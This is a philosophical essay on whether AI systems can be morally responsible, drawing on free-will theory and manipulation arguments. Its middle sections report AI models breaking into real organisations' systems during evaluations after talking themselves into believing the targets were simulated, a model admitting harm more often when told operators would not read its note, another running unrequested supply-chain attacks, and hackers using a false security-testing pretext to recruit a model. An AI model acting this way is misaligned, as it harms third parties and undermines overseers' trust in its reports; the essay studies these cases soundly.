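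Lazar attributes the GPT models' result to how OpenAI trains them, not to an inability to see that a rule is absurd. If he is right, those models are like a nurse who knows a rule makes no sense in a particular case but applies it anyway. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, they would be receptive to the reason for making an exception but not reactive to it.

In a further study, Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested whether a model's judgements were consistent with one another. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a more desirable version of the one before. A ladder about donations, for example, might go from a small gift to a huge one. The models ordered these statements as the researchers expected about 97% of the time. The researchers then made the models choose between each rung and 30 unrelated statements, asking 20 times and reversing the order in half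 of them. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a higher rung at least as often as a lower one when each is compared with the same unrelated statement. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence. GLM 4.5 Base, which had been trained to predict text but had not yet had the later training, scored 10%.

This gives some support to Keshet's doubts about ownership. The models could rank two gifts, but their other choices did not reliably reflect that ranking. But the large gap in coherence between the base model and the others shows that later training can make a system far more coherent, so incoherence may not be a permanent feature of language models.

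Lazar and May draw different conclusions from research of this kind. Lazar thinks current models probably reason about moral problems better than the median person. May thinks they lack moral competence, although future systems might have it. They disagree less than it seems, because Lazar's claim is only about recognising and understanding reasons in particular cases, and he admits that acting on them is different. The sorting tasks that psychologists gave to psychopaths also tested understanding and not action. The difference matters even more for an AI system. A hospital that lets a model control a drug pump needs to know what the model will do with it, and a good essay about morphine is only indirect evidence of that.

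### Whether responsibility requires feeling

Some philosophers argue that moral agency requires consciousness, so a model could pass every behavioral test and still not convince them that it is a moral agent. Carissa Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021) compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She argues that algorithms may do what moral agents do, but cannot understand what is bad about hurting someone because they have never felt pain or pleasure. Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that acting intentionally and being accountable both require consciousness. Part of his case is that praise, blame and punishment make no sense when the recipient cannot find anything pleasant or unpleasant.

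Véliz's claim about understanding is plausible, but people understand many harms they have never felt. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can learn that stabbing people is terrible. She can imagine what pain is like by drawing on other feelings she has had, such as fear and grief. A machine that feels nothing would have no feelings to draw on. Yet it is unclear how much of this understanding a responsible agent needs. For an attributionist, it is enough that the wrongdoer judged the victim's pain not to matter. It is also unclear whether a system without feelings can make that judgement or, like the lion, has no view about the pain at all.

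Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, argues that a robot could have much the same free will and responsibility as we do, even though he believes that human consciousness is real, special and not physical, and that robots lack it. His main reason is that conscious feelings don't seem to cause our choices. As far as anyone knows, physical events have physical causes, so brain processes cause our actions, rather than the experiences that accompany them. A robot could have a process that plays the same role.

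He supports this with evidence about how much people do without being conscious of it:

- Drivers can chat to a passenger for miles while adjusting to traffic that they are not consciously thinking about.
- People with blindsight, who have no experience of seeing, can find their way through a maze and catch things that someone throws to them.
- In an experiment by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and colleagues, people drew cards from two decks. They began to sweat before reaching for the wrong deck several minutes before they could consciously work out which deck was right.

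According to Søvik, blame can also change what people do without thinking. A man leaves the toilet seat up without thinking, his wife complains, and later he puts it down without thinking. Søvik follows Vargas in treating responsibility practices as a way to improve behaviour by influencing how people deliberate. A robot that counted blame as a reason against an action, and behaved better afterwards, would have the capacity that these practices need.

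One objection is that all these people are conscious for the rest of the day. The man with the toilet seat consciously heard the complaint and knows what it is like to be annoyed. Søvik accepts that this is a real difference. He says that a non-conscious robot would have no unified self, no thoughts that are about anything, no feelings, and no understanding in the full sense. He prefers to say that we "correct" such a robot rather than punish it.

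With those concessions, Søvik and Véliz may not disagree much about what the robot is like, but they do disagree about what responsibility is. Søvik rejects the idea that anyone deserves to suffer just for what they did, so he requires only that the robot improve when people blame it. But blaming such a robot may be no more appropriate than blaming Watson's toddler. Søvik's claim about causes is also open to doubt. Many philosophers think that a pain is itself a process in the brain. If so, the feeling does cause us to pull our hand away, and a robot without it may lack something that matters to how we choose.

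Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller distinguish between information that is conscious in the sense that a system can use it to reason and guide what it does, and information that is conscious in the sense that there is something it is like to have it. They follow Levy in thinking that responsibility requires something close to the first. A nurse who knows that a drug is lethal, and whose knowledge guides what she does, is aware of the danger in the sense that responsibility requires, whatever that awareness feels like. This is a good account of the epistemic condition, but it doesn't answer Himma's point about punishment, because having information about a penalty is not the same as suffering one.

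Recent tests bear on whether moral judgement requires feeling. If systems that presumably feel nothing can pick out what matters in a moral problem as well as people can, then feeling isn't needed for that ability. Lazar asks whether this counts against sentimentalism, the theories that ground moral judgement in emotion. A sentimentalist can reasonably reply that the models learned from people who did have feelings, just as a colour-blind historian can learn from books which paintings are red. Lazar also raises the possibility that models' moral judgements depend on internal states that serve some of the functions of emotions. If they do, that might support sentimentalism, but it would not show that the models feel anything.

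Few experts think that AI systems are conscious. Freire and colleagues report a 2020 survey in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI systems have subjective experience was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. If Himma and Véliz are right that moral agency requires consciousness, these figures are also rough estimates of the chance that AI systems meet this basic requirement.

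### Knowing that the act is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller examined each standard condition for moral responsibility to find out which ones an AI system could never meet. They concluded that the control condition is no barrier in principle. A system can detect from shouting and waving that someone is drowning, just as we do, and it can call for help. Neither AI systems nor people could have made themselves from nothing, and the effect of training on a system's values raises a problem that also applies to people with engineered characters.

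Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller also found no barrier in most of the epistemic condition. Computers already predict the consequences of different options, sometimes better than people. They say that to know an act is wrong, a system only needs something that assigns "right" or "wrong" to each act in each set of circumstances. This requirement is too weak, because the indifferent nurse could meet it, and so could a long enough list. They partly make up for this in their answer to the objection that machines don't understand why wrong acts are wrong. Using McKenna's comparison with conversation, they point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already hold a real conversation. But a system could continue a conversation about cruelty without grasping what is wrong with cruelty.

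The requirement that they think might exclude AI systems is awareness of one's own act *as one's own*. They illustrate it with a woman called Marta, who takes a substance that changes the colour of the nose of anyone with COVID-19. She looks in the mirror, but because of the light she doesn't see that her nose has changed, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that a certain person is doing wrong but not that she is that person. It would be unfair to blame her for carrying on.

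Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". Knowing facts about the world, however many, does not seem to be enough for it. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an example from David Lewis in which two robots, C3PO and R2D2, know everything about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. Each might still not know which robot it is. Similarly, the hospital system might process a log entry about a program tripling a patient's dose and write a sensible paragraph about the danger without connecting the entry to its own last command.

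Whether an AI system could have *de se* knowledge depends on what that knowledge is. Some philosophers explain it through conscious experience, which would make the question as hard as whether an AI system could be conscious. Sebastián has traced it to self-maintenance, the way living things maintain the conditions for their own survival, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor deny that *de se* thoughts are a special kind of thought. If they are right, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say, this condition gives no good reason for the common reluctance to see AI systems as moral agents.

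In the experiments that Fenoglio reviews, current models partly recognise text they produced earlier. In one study, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model to see whether this affected the model's reports about its own state. Sometimes it did, but very unreliably. A self-aware agent would have these abilities, and someone who explains *de se* knowledge by what it does might consider them sufficient for it. A hospital system that read the log entry and immediately cancelled its own command would be using the information as Marta uses hers when she turns round and goes home.

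The word "own" is harder to apply to an AI system than to Marta. A company may run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, and the model tripled the dose in only one of them. The system could not work out which of these runs it is from facts about the model, such as its name or usual tendencies. Its input may include a record of its earlier commands, but by Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's reasoning, that is not enough unless the system treats the record as showing what it did itself.

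## False beliefs and alternatives in AI systems

Even if the hospital's AI system understood enough about morphine and death to be a moral agent, it might have an excuse if someone had given it the wrong patient's chart. A language model cannot look at the patient and depends on its input, which can be wrong or deliberately misleading. The nurse with the swapped vial could have held it up to the light or phoned the pharmacy. Some AI systems can also check things, by searching the web or running a test, but only with tools that someone else set up.

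Models also have an unusual reason to doubt that a situation is real, because developers often test them in invented ones full of realistic detail. A model that treats a realistic scene as an exercise is therefore sometimes right. A nurse on an ordinary ward who thought her patients were actors would be deluded, but a model that made a similar guess might have good evidence for it.

### The espionage campaign

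Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. The story was plausible because companies hire people to attack their systems to find weak points. The hackers also split the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

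Anthropic's account gives little direct evidence of what Claude believed. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so its cooperation suggests that the story affected what it did. But the work also included collecting private data and sorting it by its value to an intelligence service, which was evidence against the story. An honest tester may need to prove that she could have taken a client's secrets, but she seldom needs to take and catalogue them.

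Whether a person's ignorance would be culpable here depends on how much of the work she saw. A technician who handled one harmless-looking fragment would be like the careful nurse who trusted the label. One who saw the whole campaign and never asked for proof of the clients' permission would be more like the nurse who accepts an unmarked syringe from a stranger. It is hard to say which nurse Claude resembles more. Human technicians might compare notes, whereas separate runs of a model share only what the surrounding software passes between them. Either way, the operators are as guilty as if they had done all the work themselves.

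### The evaluations that reached real companies

In the second case, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were misled unintentionally. Anthropic was measuring how well its models could break into computers. In each exercise, a model received a fictional scenario and had to find secret information on another machine. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the exercises. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found that three models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

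This resembles the jammed machine that mislabelled a vial, and at first Anthropic considered it a similar honest mistake. It said the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed the prompt, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values.

Later in 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected this account. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The earlier account had relied mainly on the models' "chain of thought", the text a model generates before each action, which may leave out or misdescribe what leads to the action. For the new assessment, researchers also showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the models, interrupted the recorded runs to ask questions, and edited the records and reran the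 models from the point of the edit. They disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which they had not yet examined as closely.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, was given an exercise in which the fictional company shared a name with a real one. In all four runs, it eventually concluded that the system was real, and carried on. It obtained passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. It assumed that the company must be part of the exercise because the company had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network, and it hardly ever questioned this.

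A nurse is told to practise injections on a dummy called Mr Reed. She can't find the dummy, so she injects a patient called Mr Reed in the next ward. Her instructions were confusing, but her ignorance is culpable because she could easily have asked someone.

The second model, a research prototype, has a better excuse. When its assigned target shut down, the model went looking for it and reached the open internet. It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real, and the evidence was mixed. For example, security certificates matched the genuine ones, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, assumed that nearby companies' computers were targets in the same exercise, and broke into one of them. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

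But the prototype did not weigh the evidence fairly. During the run, the model classified only 31% of the items as signs of a real network, while a fresh copy looking at each item separately classified 66% that way. When the researchers later asked the model whether its reasoning had been biased, it always admitted this at least in part. A person who made the same inquiry would deserve credit for it, and some blame for letting her wish to finish the task influence the result.

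Claude Mythos 5 has the weakest excuse. It planned to publish a malicious software package in a public library used by programmers worldwide. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. A model's training text ends at some earlier date, so the true date can look false. It also tried to find money for a phone number it needed to register an account, which an exercise would be unlikely to require. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

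Fresh copies of Mythos 5 classified 79% of what the original had seen as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly did so in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers soon after it had settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It also acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, instead of 13%, when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

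If a person did this, her ignorance would look severely culpable. She knew that the act would be wrong if the internet was real, she had good evidence that it was real, and she argued herself out of believing it. Rosen's regress argument requires blame to trace back to a knowing wrong, and even he might find one when she dismissed her own doubt. Guerrero would not require a knowing wrong, since he thinks a suspicion can be enough. On his view, if there is even a one in ten chance that she is attacking strangers, she has to stop and find out.

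It is less clear that Mythos 5 had such a doubt. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 19% of the actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation, the tool's output described the environment as real. But its output can be made up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

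### Scores, probabilities and reruns

A language model often produces different outputs when engineers give it exactly the same input many times. Whether the model could have done otherwise depends on what causes the difference.

At each step, the model gives every possible next piece of text a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

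Here *z*ᵢ is the score of option *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that an engineer or user can set. The expression exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and Σⱼ means adding up the results for all the options. The software draws one option at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this for the next piece.

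Suppose the hospital system's next word will determine what it does. The scores are 3 for "keep" (the current dose), 2 for "ask" (a doctor) and 1 for "triple" (the dose). At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to about 30.19. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probabilities in the second row.

| Temperature | Keep | Ask | Triple |
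|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If engineers run this prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1, they should expect the system to keep the dose in about 67 runs, ask a doctor in about 24 and triple the dose in about 9. Another 100 runs could easily include 6 or 12 triple doses.

Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores. "Keep" is 2.7 times as likely as "ask" at a temperature of 1, but about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At exactly zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software picks the option with the highest score instead. All 100 runs then keep the dose, unless rounding differences in the hardware change which of two close scores is higher. A real answer involves hundreds of these steps, and one unlikely word near the beginning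 can change the rest.

A deterministic program usually generates the draws from a starting number called a seed. The same seed produces the same draws, so they are not random in the philosopher's sense. The 100 runs differ because they have different seeds, which means they don't have exactly the same past. The consequence argument holds the past fixed, so an incompatibilist can say that each run had only one possible outcome.

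Engineers could instead take the draws from a physical process that really is undetermined. Then two runs with exactly the same past could end differently, but the patient's dose would depend on chance. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 2 can also make a triple dose more than ten times as likely, but it would be odd to say that this gives the system more control over the dose.

### The Astra result

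According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its task. Such an attack reaches its targets through software or services they depend on. The test was a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

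Astra did not complete the attack in the other 70.8% of runs, but this does not show that it could have refrained in every run. In some of those 70.8%, the model may have tried and failed, or never found an opportunity. Even if it held back in all of them, we cannot tell why from the percentage. Perhaps the model attacked only when it had misread the limits of its task, in which case it had at least some control over whether it attacked. Or the runs may have differed only in their random draws, and the model had no control over the outcome.

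To find out whether a model is responding to reasons, testers have to change the reasons and see whether the rate changes. They could say explicitly that the other systems are off limits, or that real people depend on them. They could also change something irrelevant, such as the names of the machines. If the rate fell to nearly zero when the reasons changed and stayed the same when only irrelevant details did, the model would be responding to reasons.

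Guidance control requires that a different reason could have led to a different act, and the hospital example shows why rerunning a single prompt can't test for this. Suppose someone adds to the chart that the patient is dangerously sensitive to morphine, and the score for "triple" falls from 1 to −3. Its probability drops from 9% to about 0.2%. Changing the day of the week instead leaves it at 9%. Another system might triple the dose 9% of the time whatever the chart said. The two systems would look the same in 100 runs of the original prompt, but only the first has anything like guidance control.

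A system can also have this kind of control even if it always responds the same way to the same input. At a temperature of zero, the first system would always keep the dose when given one chart and might always ask a doctor when given another.

### Changing the reasons

Anthropic's experiments with edited records are tests of this kind. The table shows what happened when the researchers restarted two of the models shortly before important decisions. "Stopped" means the model ended its attack or activity.

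| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added clues that the internet was real | Mentioned this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went on with its plan about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it |
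| Mythos 5 | Reminded it, immediately before it acted, that only named systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns |
| Research prototype | Nothing | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research prototype | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Never stopped |
| Research prototype | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real | Always stopped |

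In the first experiment, Mythos 5 recognised a reason to stop but did not act on it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, it was receptive to the reason but not reactive to it. It did react when the evidence was unmistakable, which may be enough for guidance control on their undemanding standard. But Mele's agoraphobic man also meets that standard, because he would go outdoors if there were a fire. A person who avoided harming strangers only when told outright that they were real would not respond to moral reasons much better than this man responds to reasons to go outdoors.

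The reminders about which systems were off limits had lost much of their influence three steps later, even though the rule was still just as good a reason to avoid those systems. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. People also find it hard to abandon a plan once they have started, though most can remember a prohibition for a few minutes.

In the first report, Anthropic pointed out that the research prototype, the newest of the three models, stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. In the reruns, it did so only about once in eighteen attempts, which undermines a hopeful conclusion in that report. The real company's name still mattered, since the model never stopped when the researchers replaced the name.

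The model's perfect score in the last row is harder to interpret, because writing part of the model's reasoning for it may change the mechanism as well as the reasons, much as Black would by taking control of Jones's brain.

The researchers also changed the prototype's instructions so that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid justification. In every rerun, it then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. Lacking an official way to quit is a poor excuse for a person who breaks into a company's computers, because she can stop typing. A model's software may keep prompting it for another action, but the prototype could still have declared the real systems out of bounds, as it did at the end of its original run.

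Opus 4.7 responded to a different reason. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model carried it out much less often. This suggests that the model was sensitive to permission, even though it had not checked whether it had any.

These experiments have several weaknesses. Another model often had to invent the outside systems' replies, models did much of the grading, and each rerun began from a record that already contained some of the earlier misconduct. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. Even so, they are better evidence about control than a model acting differently in different runs.

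### Functional free will

Some philosophers think that AI systems can have alternatives in the full sense that free will requires. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) applies his three conditions for free will, which concern intentions, alternatives and control, to AI. Using a method borrowed from Dennett, he tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether our best explanation of what it does treats it as an agent that chooses.

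List thinks many AI systems meet the first condition, because it's often easier to explain what they do by their goals and their picture of the world than by billions of calculations. He cites research showing that language models contain internal maps of where places are and when events happened. Systems that meet the first condition then almost automatically meet the second. We explain why a self-driving car went through a junction by saying that it could have stopped or gone on and that something led it to go on. This explanation makes sense only if the car had both options.

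On List's view, a program can have alternatives even if it is deterministic, as a model running at a temperature of zero may be. As with the nurse whose state of mind could correspond to either of two brain states, he asks what is possible given the system's goals and representations, not given every number in its memory. List also doesn't think that being predictable makes a choice less free. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other", and List takes him to have meant that he could not recant without abandoning his values. A model that refuses a cruel request in 100 runs out of 100 could be free in the same way.

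List holds that a system controls an action only if it would not have performed the action without the intention, and would have performed it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. The Mythos 5 experiments complicate this condition. The model kept describing the internet as simulated, but when the researchers' clues weakened that description, its actions hardly changed, so its stated belief seems to have had little effect on them. Its actions may have depended instead on its aim of completing the exercise, and List could say that the model controlled them through that aim. But a user who relied on the model's explanation would have misunderstood why it acted as it did.

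In 2025, Frank Martela reached a similar conclusion about particular systems. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he drew on Dennett and List to argue that some AI agents meet all three conditions. One of his examples is Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game *Minecraft*. It proposes its own next task, writes code to carry it out, and keeps the code that works. His other examples are imaginary military drones. Martela says these agents have functional free will and thinks that moral responsibility may be moving from developers to the AI systems.

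List would attribute free will to a system only when treating it as an agent explains it better. This is his answer to the objection that his account grants free will too easily, even to a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to turn on the heating. He says we can explain a thermostat just as well, and more simply, without mentioning choice, and he says the same about a chess computer.

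List says that an AI system may qualify if it is so complex that explanations without intentions are practically infeasible. But researchers keep getting better at explaining what happens inside language models. If they found a complete and simple explanation of Voyager, Voyager might seem to lose its free will even though nothing about it had changed. List can reply that the usefulness of intentions in explanations is only evidence that a system really is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. But that evidence could then mislead us about today's systems, and we would need to know what being an agent involves.

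Sven Nyholm objects that such systems act only when people tell them to, and he prefers to describe a person and a machine acting together under the person's direction. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it wakes up. His comparison works for a long task like Voyager's, in which the program makes many decisions after a person starts it.

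Even if List is right about free will, Martela's conclusion about responsibility does not follow. List says moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, and he thinks animals may have free will without it. Voyager can decide to make a pickaxe, but that decision is not evidence that it can recognise a moral reason.

### Verschure's six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure has proposed a more demanding list in two papers that appeared in late 2026 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* describes how one of them begins with Noor Inayat Khan, a wireless operator for the resistance in occupied Paris. In 1943, after her network collapsed, she turned down a chance to leave and kept transmitting. The Germans captured her that October and executed her the following year. Verschure thinks that a choice like hers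 draws on six capacities, which together make up what he calls Responsible Autonomy. Someone who finds a wallet on the way to work might use all of them:

- **Active decoupling:** she can think about what is not in front of her, such as the owner discovering the loss.
- **Endogenous drive:** she has needs and priorities of her own, such as getting to work on time.
- **Leeway:** she has several courses of action available and can consider them.
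- **Normative self-governance:** a rule, such as respecting other people's property, affects her decision.
- **Diachronic integrity:** her choice fits commitments that she keeps over time.
- **Experiential ownership:** she has a sense that she started the action and controlled it.

All six capacities come in degrees, so a hurried person might have less leeway than someone with time to think. Verschure has a theory of how the brain produces them, with five levels of control over behaviour. RBC-Ukraine reports that the theory behind it has been the subject of more than 370 studies, including some on rehabilitation after strokes. Such studies can support a theory of how people control their movements without showing that these six capacities are what makes a choice free.

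Verschure's proposed tests for AI systems, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, are meant to identify the process that produces an answer. Suppose a model always refuses to reveal patients' records. It might weigh the patients' privacy against other considerations, or a separate filter might block certain words. Testers would try to find that process, alter it, and check whether the model's decisions changed as they had predicted. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its reruns, but mostly altered what the model read. Outsiders who can only send questions to a system may not be able to run such tests, and Verschure would then leave the capacity undetermined.

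Even with full access to a system, researchers can test what a process does by altering it, but it is hard to see how they could establish that the system has a *sense* of having acted. If experiential ownership requires conscious experience, it raises the same difficulty as Véliz's and Himma's arguments.

According to RBC-Ukraine, the researchers concluded that no current AI system has Responsible Autonomy. They applied their six criteria to two safety incidents from 2026 and found that the systems involved failed at least three. People had set the systems' goals and rules and could change or cancel them.

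The second reason is weaker than it looks. Black could have overruled Jones at any moment, but Jones still seems responsible because Black never did. Similarly, if people could have cancelled a system's goals but didn't, that power alone does not show that the system lacked control over what it did.

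## Agents whose values were shaped by others

Unlike Black, who never used his power over Jones, the group that brainwashed the nurse used its power over her for months. The brainwashed nurse still knows what she is doing and can respond to reasons, so if she is less to blame than the greedy nurse, it must be because of where her values came from. But the greedy nurse didn't choose the values she started with either, since they came from her genes, her parents and luck.

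In a manipulation argument, incompatibilists describe someone whose values or reasoning other people have secretly engineered, then claim that anyone whose actions are causally determined is no more responsible than the engineered person. Critics have to explain either why the engineered person is responsible or why the rest of us are different. Their answers also matter for AI systems, because developers deliberately shape how those systems behave.

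### Professor Plum

Pereboom's argument is about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for his own advantage. Determinism is true in all four of its cases, and Plum always meets the conditions that compatibilists usually propose. His thinking responds to reasons, and he approves of the desire he acts on. Only the source of his selfishness changes. The first case below follows the recent version quoted by De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*:

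- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain from a distance press a button just before he starts to think about what to do. They know that this will make his reasoning strongly selfish and that he will decide to kill White.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists program Plum in advance to reason in this way and reach the same decision.
- **Case 3:** Plum grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies.
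- **Case 4:** Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, and nobody has manipulated him.

Pereboom argues as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible for killing White in Case 1.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 bears on his responsibility, and the same is true of Cases 2 and 3 and of Cases 3 and 4.
3. Plum is therefore not responsible in any of the cases.
4. The best explanation is that factors beyond his control determined his decision.
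5. If determinism is true, factors beyond our control determine all our decisions, so nobody is responsible for anything.

The argument is persuasive because each case is so similar to the next. That similarity also calls for caution, because small differences can add up to a large one, as they do over the thousands of days in which a child becomes an adult. Pereboom can reply that his opponents should still be able to say what important difference has appeared by Case 4.

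### The zygote argument

Mele's zygote argument does without the laboratory. Diana is a goddess who knows the laws of nature of her deterministic universe and its complete state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time, so she creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. Diana knows that it will develop into a man called Ernie and that he will bring the event about. Suppose the event is a murder. Ernie has an ordinary life, thinks carefully about whether to kill his victim, and does exactly what Diana planned. Mele sets out the argument like this:

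1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Determinism therefore rules out freedom and responsibility.

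Mickelson (2020) objects in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* that the premises don't support this conclusion. They imply that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible, but not that determinism is the reason. Galen Strawson, for instance, thinks nobody is ultimately responsible in any universe. He argues that people choose according to what they are like, so to be ultimately responsible they would have to have chosen what they are like. But they would already have had to be a certain way to make that choice. He could accept both of Mele's premises without thinking that determinism makes any difference.

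Even without that problem, the reason for accepting the second premise makes the first less obvious. Because Diana does all her work before Ernie exists, the second premise is much more plausible than the claim that Plum in Case 1 is just like everyone else. But Ernie has also had thirty years to learn from other people and change his mind, and it is not absurd to blame him for a murder. Stephen Kearns presents a similar difficulty as a dilemma. If manipulation undermines responsibility, a manipulated person differs from an ordinary determined one. If it doesn't, an incompatibilist should be able to describe an unmanipulated, determined person who still seems blameless, but Kearns thinks that unmanipulated, determined people don't seem blameless.

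### Blaming the manipulated person anyway

McKenna uses the term *hard-line reply* for the claim that the manipulated person is responsible. Frankfurt is committed to this reply in nearly every case, because he thinks that only a person's present state of mind matters. He compared two drug addicts who will both give in to their craving, one who hates it and one who is glad to have it. Frankfurt held that only the willing addict acts freely, because that addict wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. Philosophers call this view structural because it depends on how a person's attitudes fit together now, not on how she came to have them. The brainwashed nurse wants to kill her patient and approves of wanting to, so on this view she is as responsible as the greedy nurse.

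Mele's example makes Frankfurt's view hard to accept. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, so he freely set out to get rid of his scruples and succeeded. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth and could not even consider seriously hurting anyone. One night, psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and replace them with Chuck's. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. But the desire fits all her new values, she sees no good reason to resist it, and she kills him that afternoon. Frankfurt has to say that Sally is just as responsible as Chuck. Her approval of her desire doesn't justify this conclusion, because the psychologists implanted the approval too.

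McKenna's own reply to Pereboom is more cautious. He starts with Case 4, where an open-minded person should be undecided whether Plum is responsible. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, that person should also be undecided about Case 1. This is fair, since Pereboom can't assume that his premises work in only one direction. But it gives us no reason to blame Sally, and someone who is sure that Sally is blameless can reasonably let that settle any doubts about Case 4.

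To make the hard line more attractive, McKenna points to real people whose values undergo sudden, unplanned changes, such as some new parents and religious converts. We hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. But a convert usually keeps many of her old values and can use them to question the new ones, whereas the psychologists erased every value Sally could have used in this way.

McKenna also suggests that Sally is as responsible for the killing she commits as Chuck is for his, but that Chuck is responsible for more things because he is also to blame for having become a killer. Taylor Cyr and others think compatibilists should say that some manipulated people are less responsible. Martin Montminy and Daniel Tinney, for example, think Plum is less blameworthy in Case 1 because doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people.

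Todd uses this idea to argue against compatibilism. If Diana's plan even *reduces* how blameworthy Ernie is, and if Ernie is no different from anyone else in a deterministic universe, then determinism reduces how blameworthy everybody is. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept this. They seem to be right, because compatibilism is the claim that people can be responsible in a deterministic universe, not that they are as responsible as we normally think.

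### The manipulator's intention

Philosophers who give a *soft-line* reply accept that the manipulated person is not responsible and look for a difference between her and the rest of us. One possible difference is that somebody else planned the act, which is true in all these stories except the last two of Pereboom's. Perhaps Sally is not to blame for killing George because the psychologists used her as a tool.

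Experiments suggest that other people's plans affect how we assign blame. In studies published in 2015, Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw asked people to judge someone who did something wrong in circumstances that a third party had created. Some participants read that the third party had intended the wrong act, and others read that he had not. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less when the third party had intended the act, but only if the act closely matched the plan. The researchers traced this effect to participants' belief that the third party was controlling the wrongdoer.

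In a 2012 study, Chandra Sripada asked why people think a manipulated person is unfree. He measured whether participants thought the manipulation had damaged the person's psychological capacities, and whether they thought the person lacked ultimate control over his actions. Their judgements about freedom depended on the perceived damage and not on ultimate control. This is a difficulty for Pereboom, whose argument depends on people excusing Plum *because* factors beyond his control determined his decision. But neither study shows whether participants were right to assign blame as they did.

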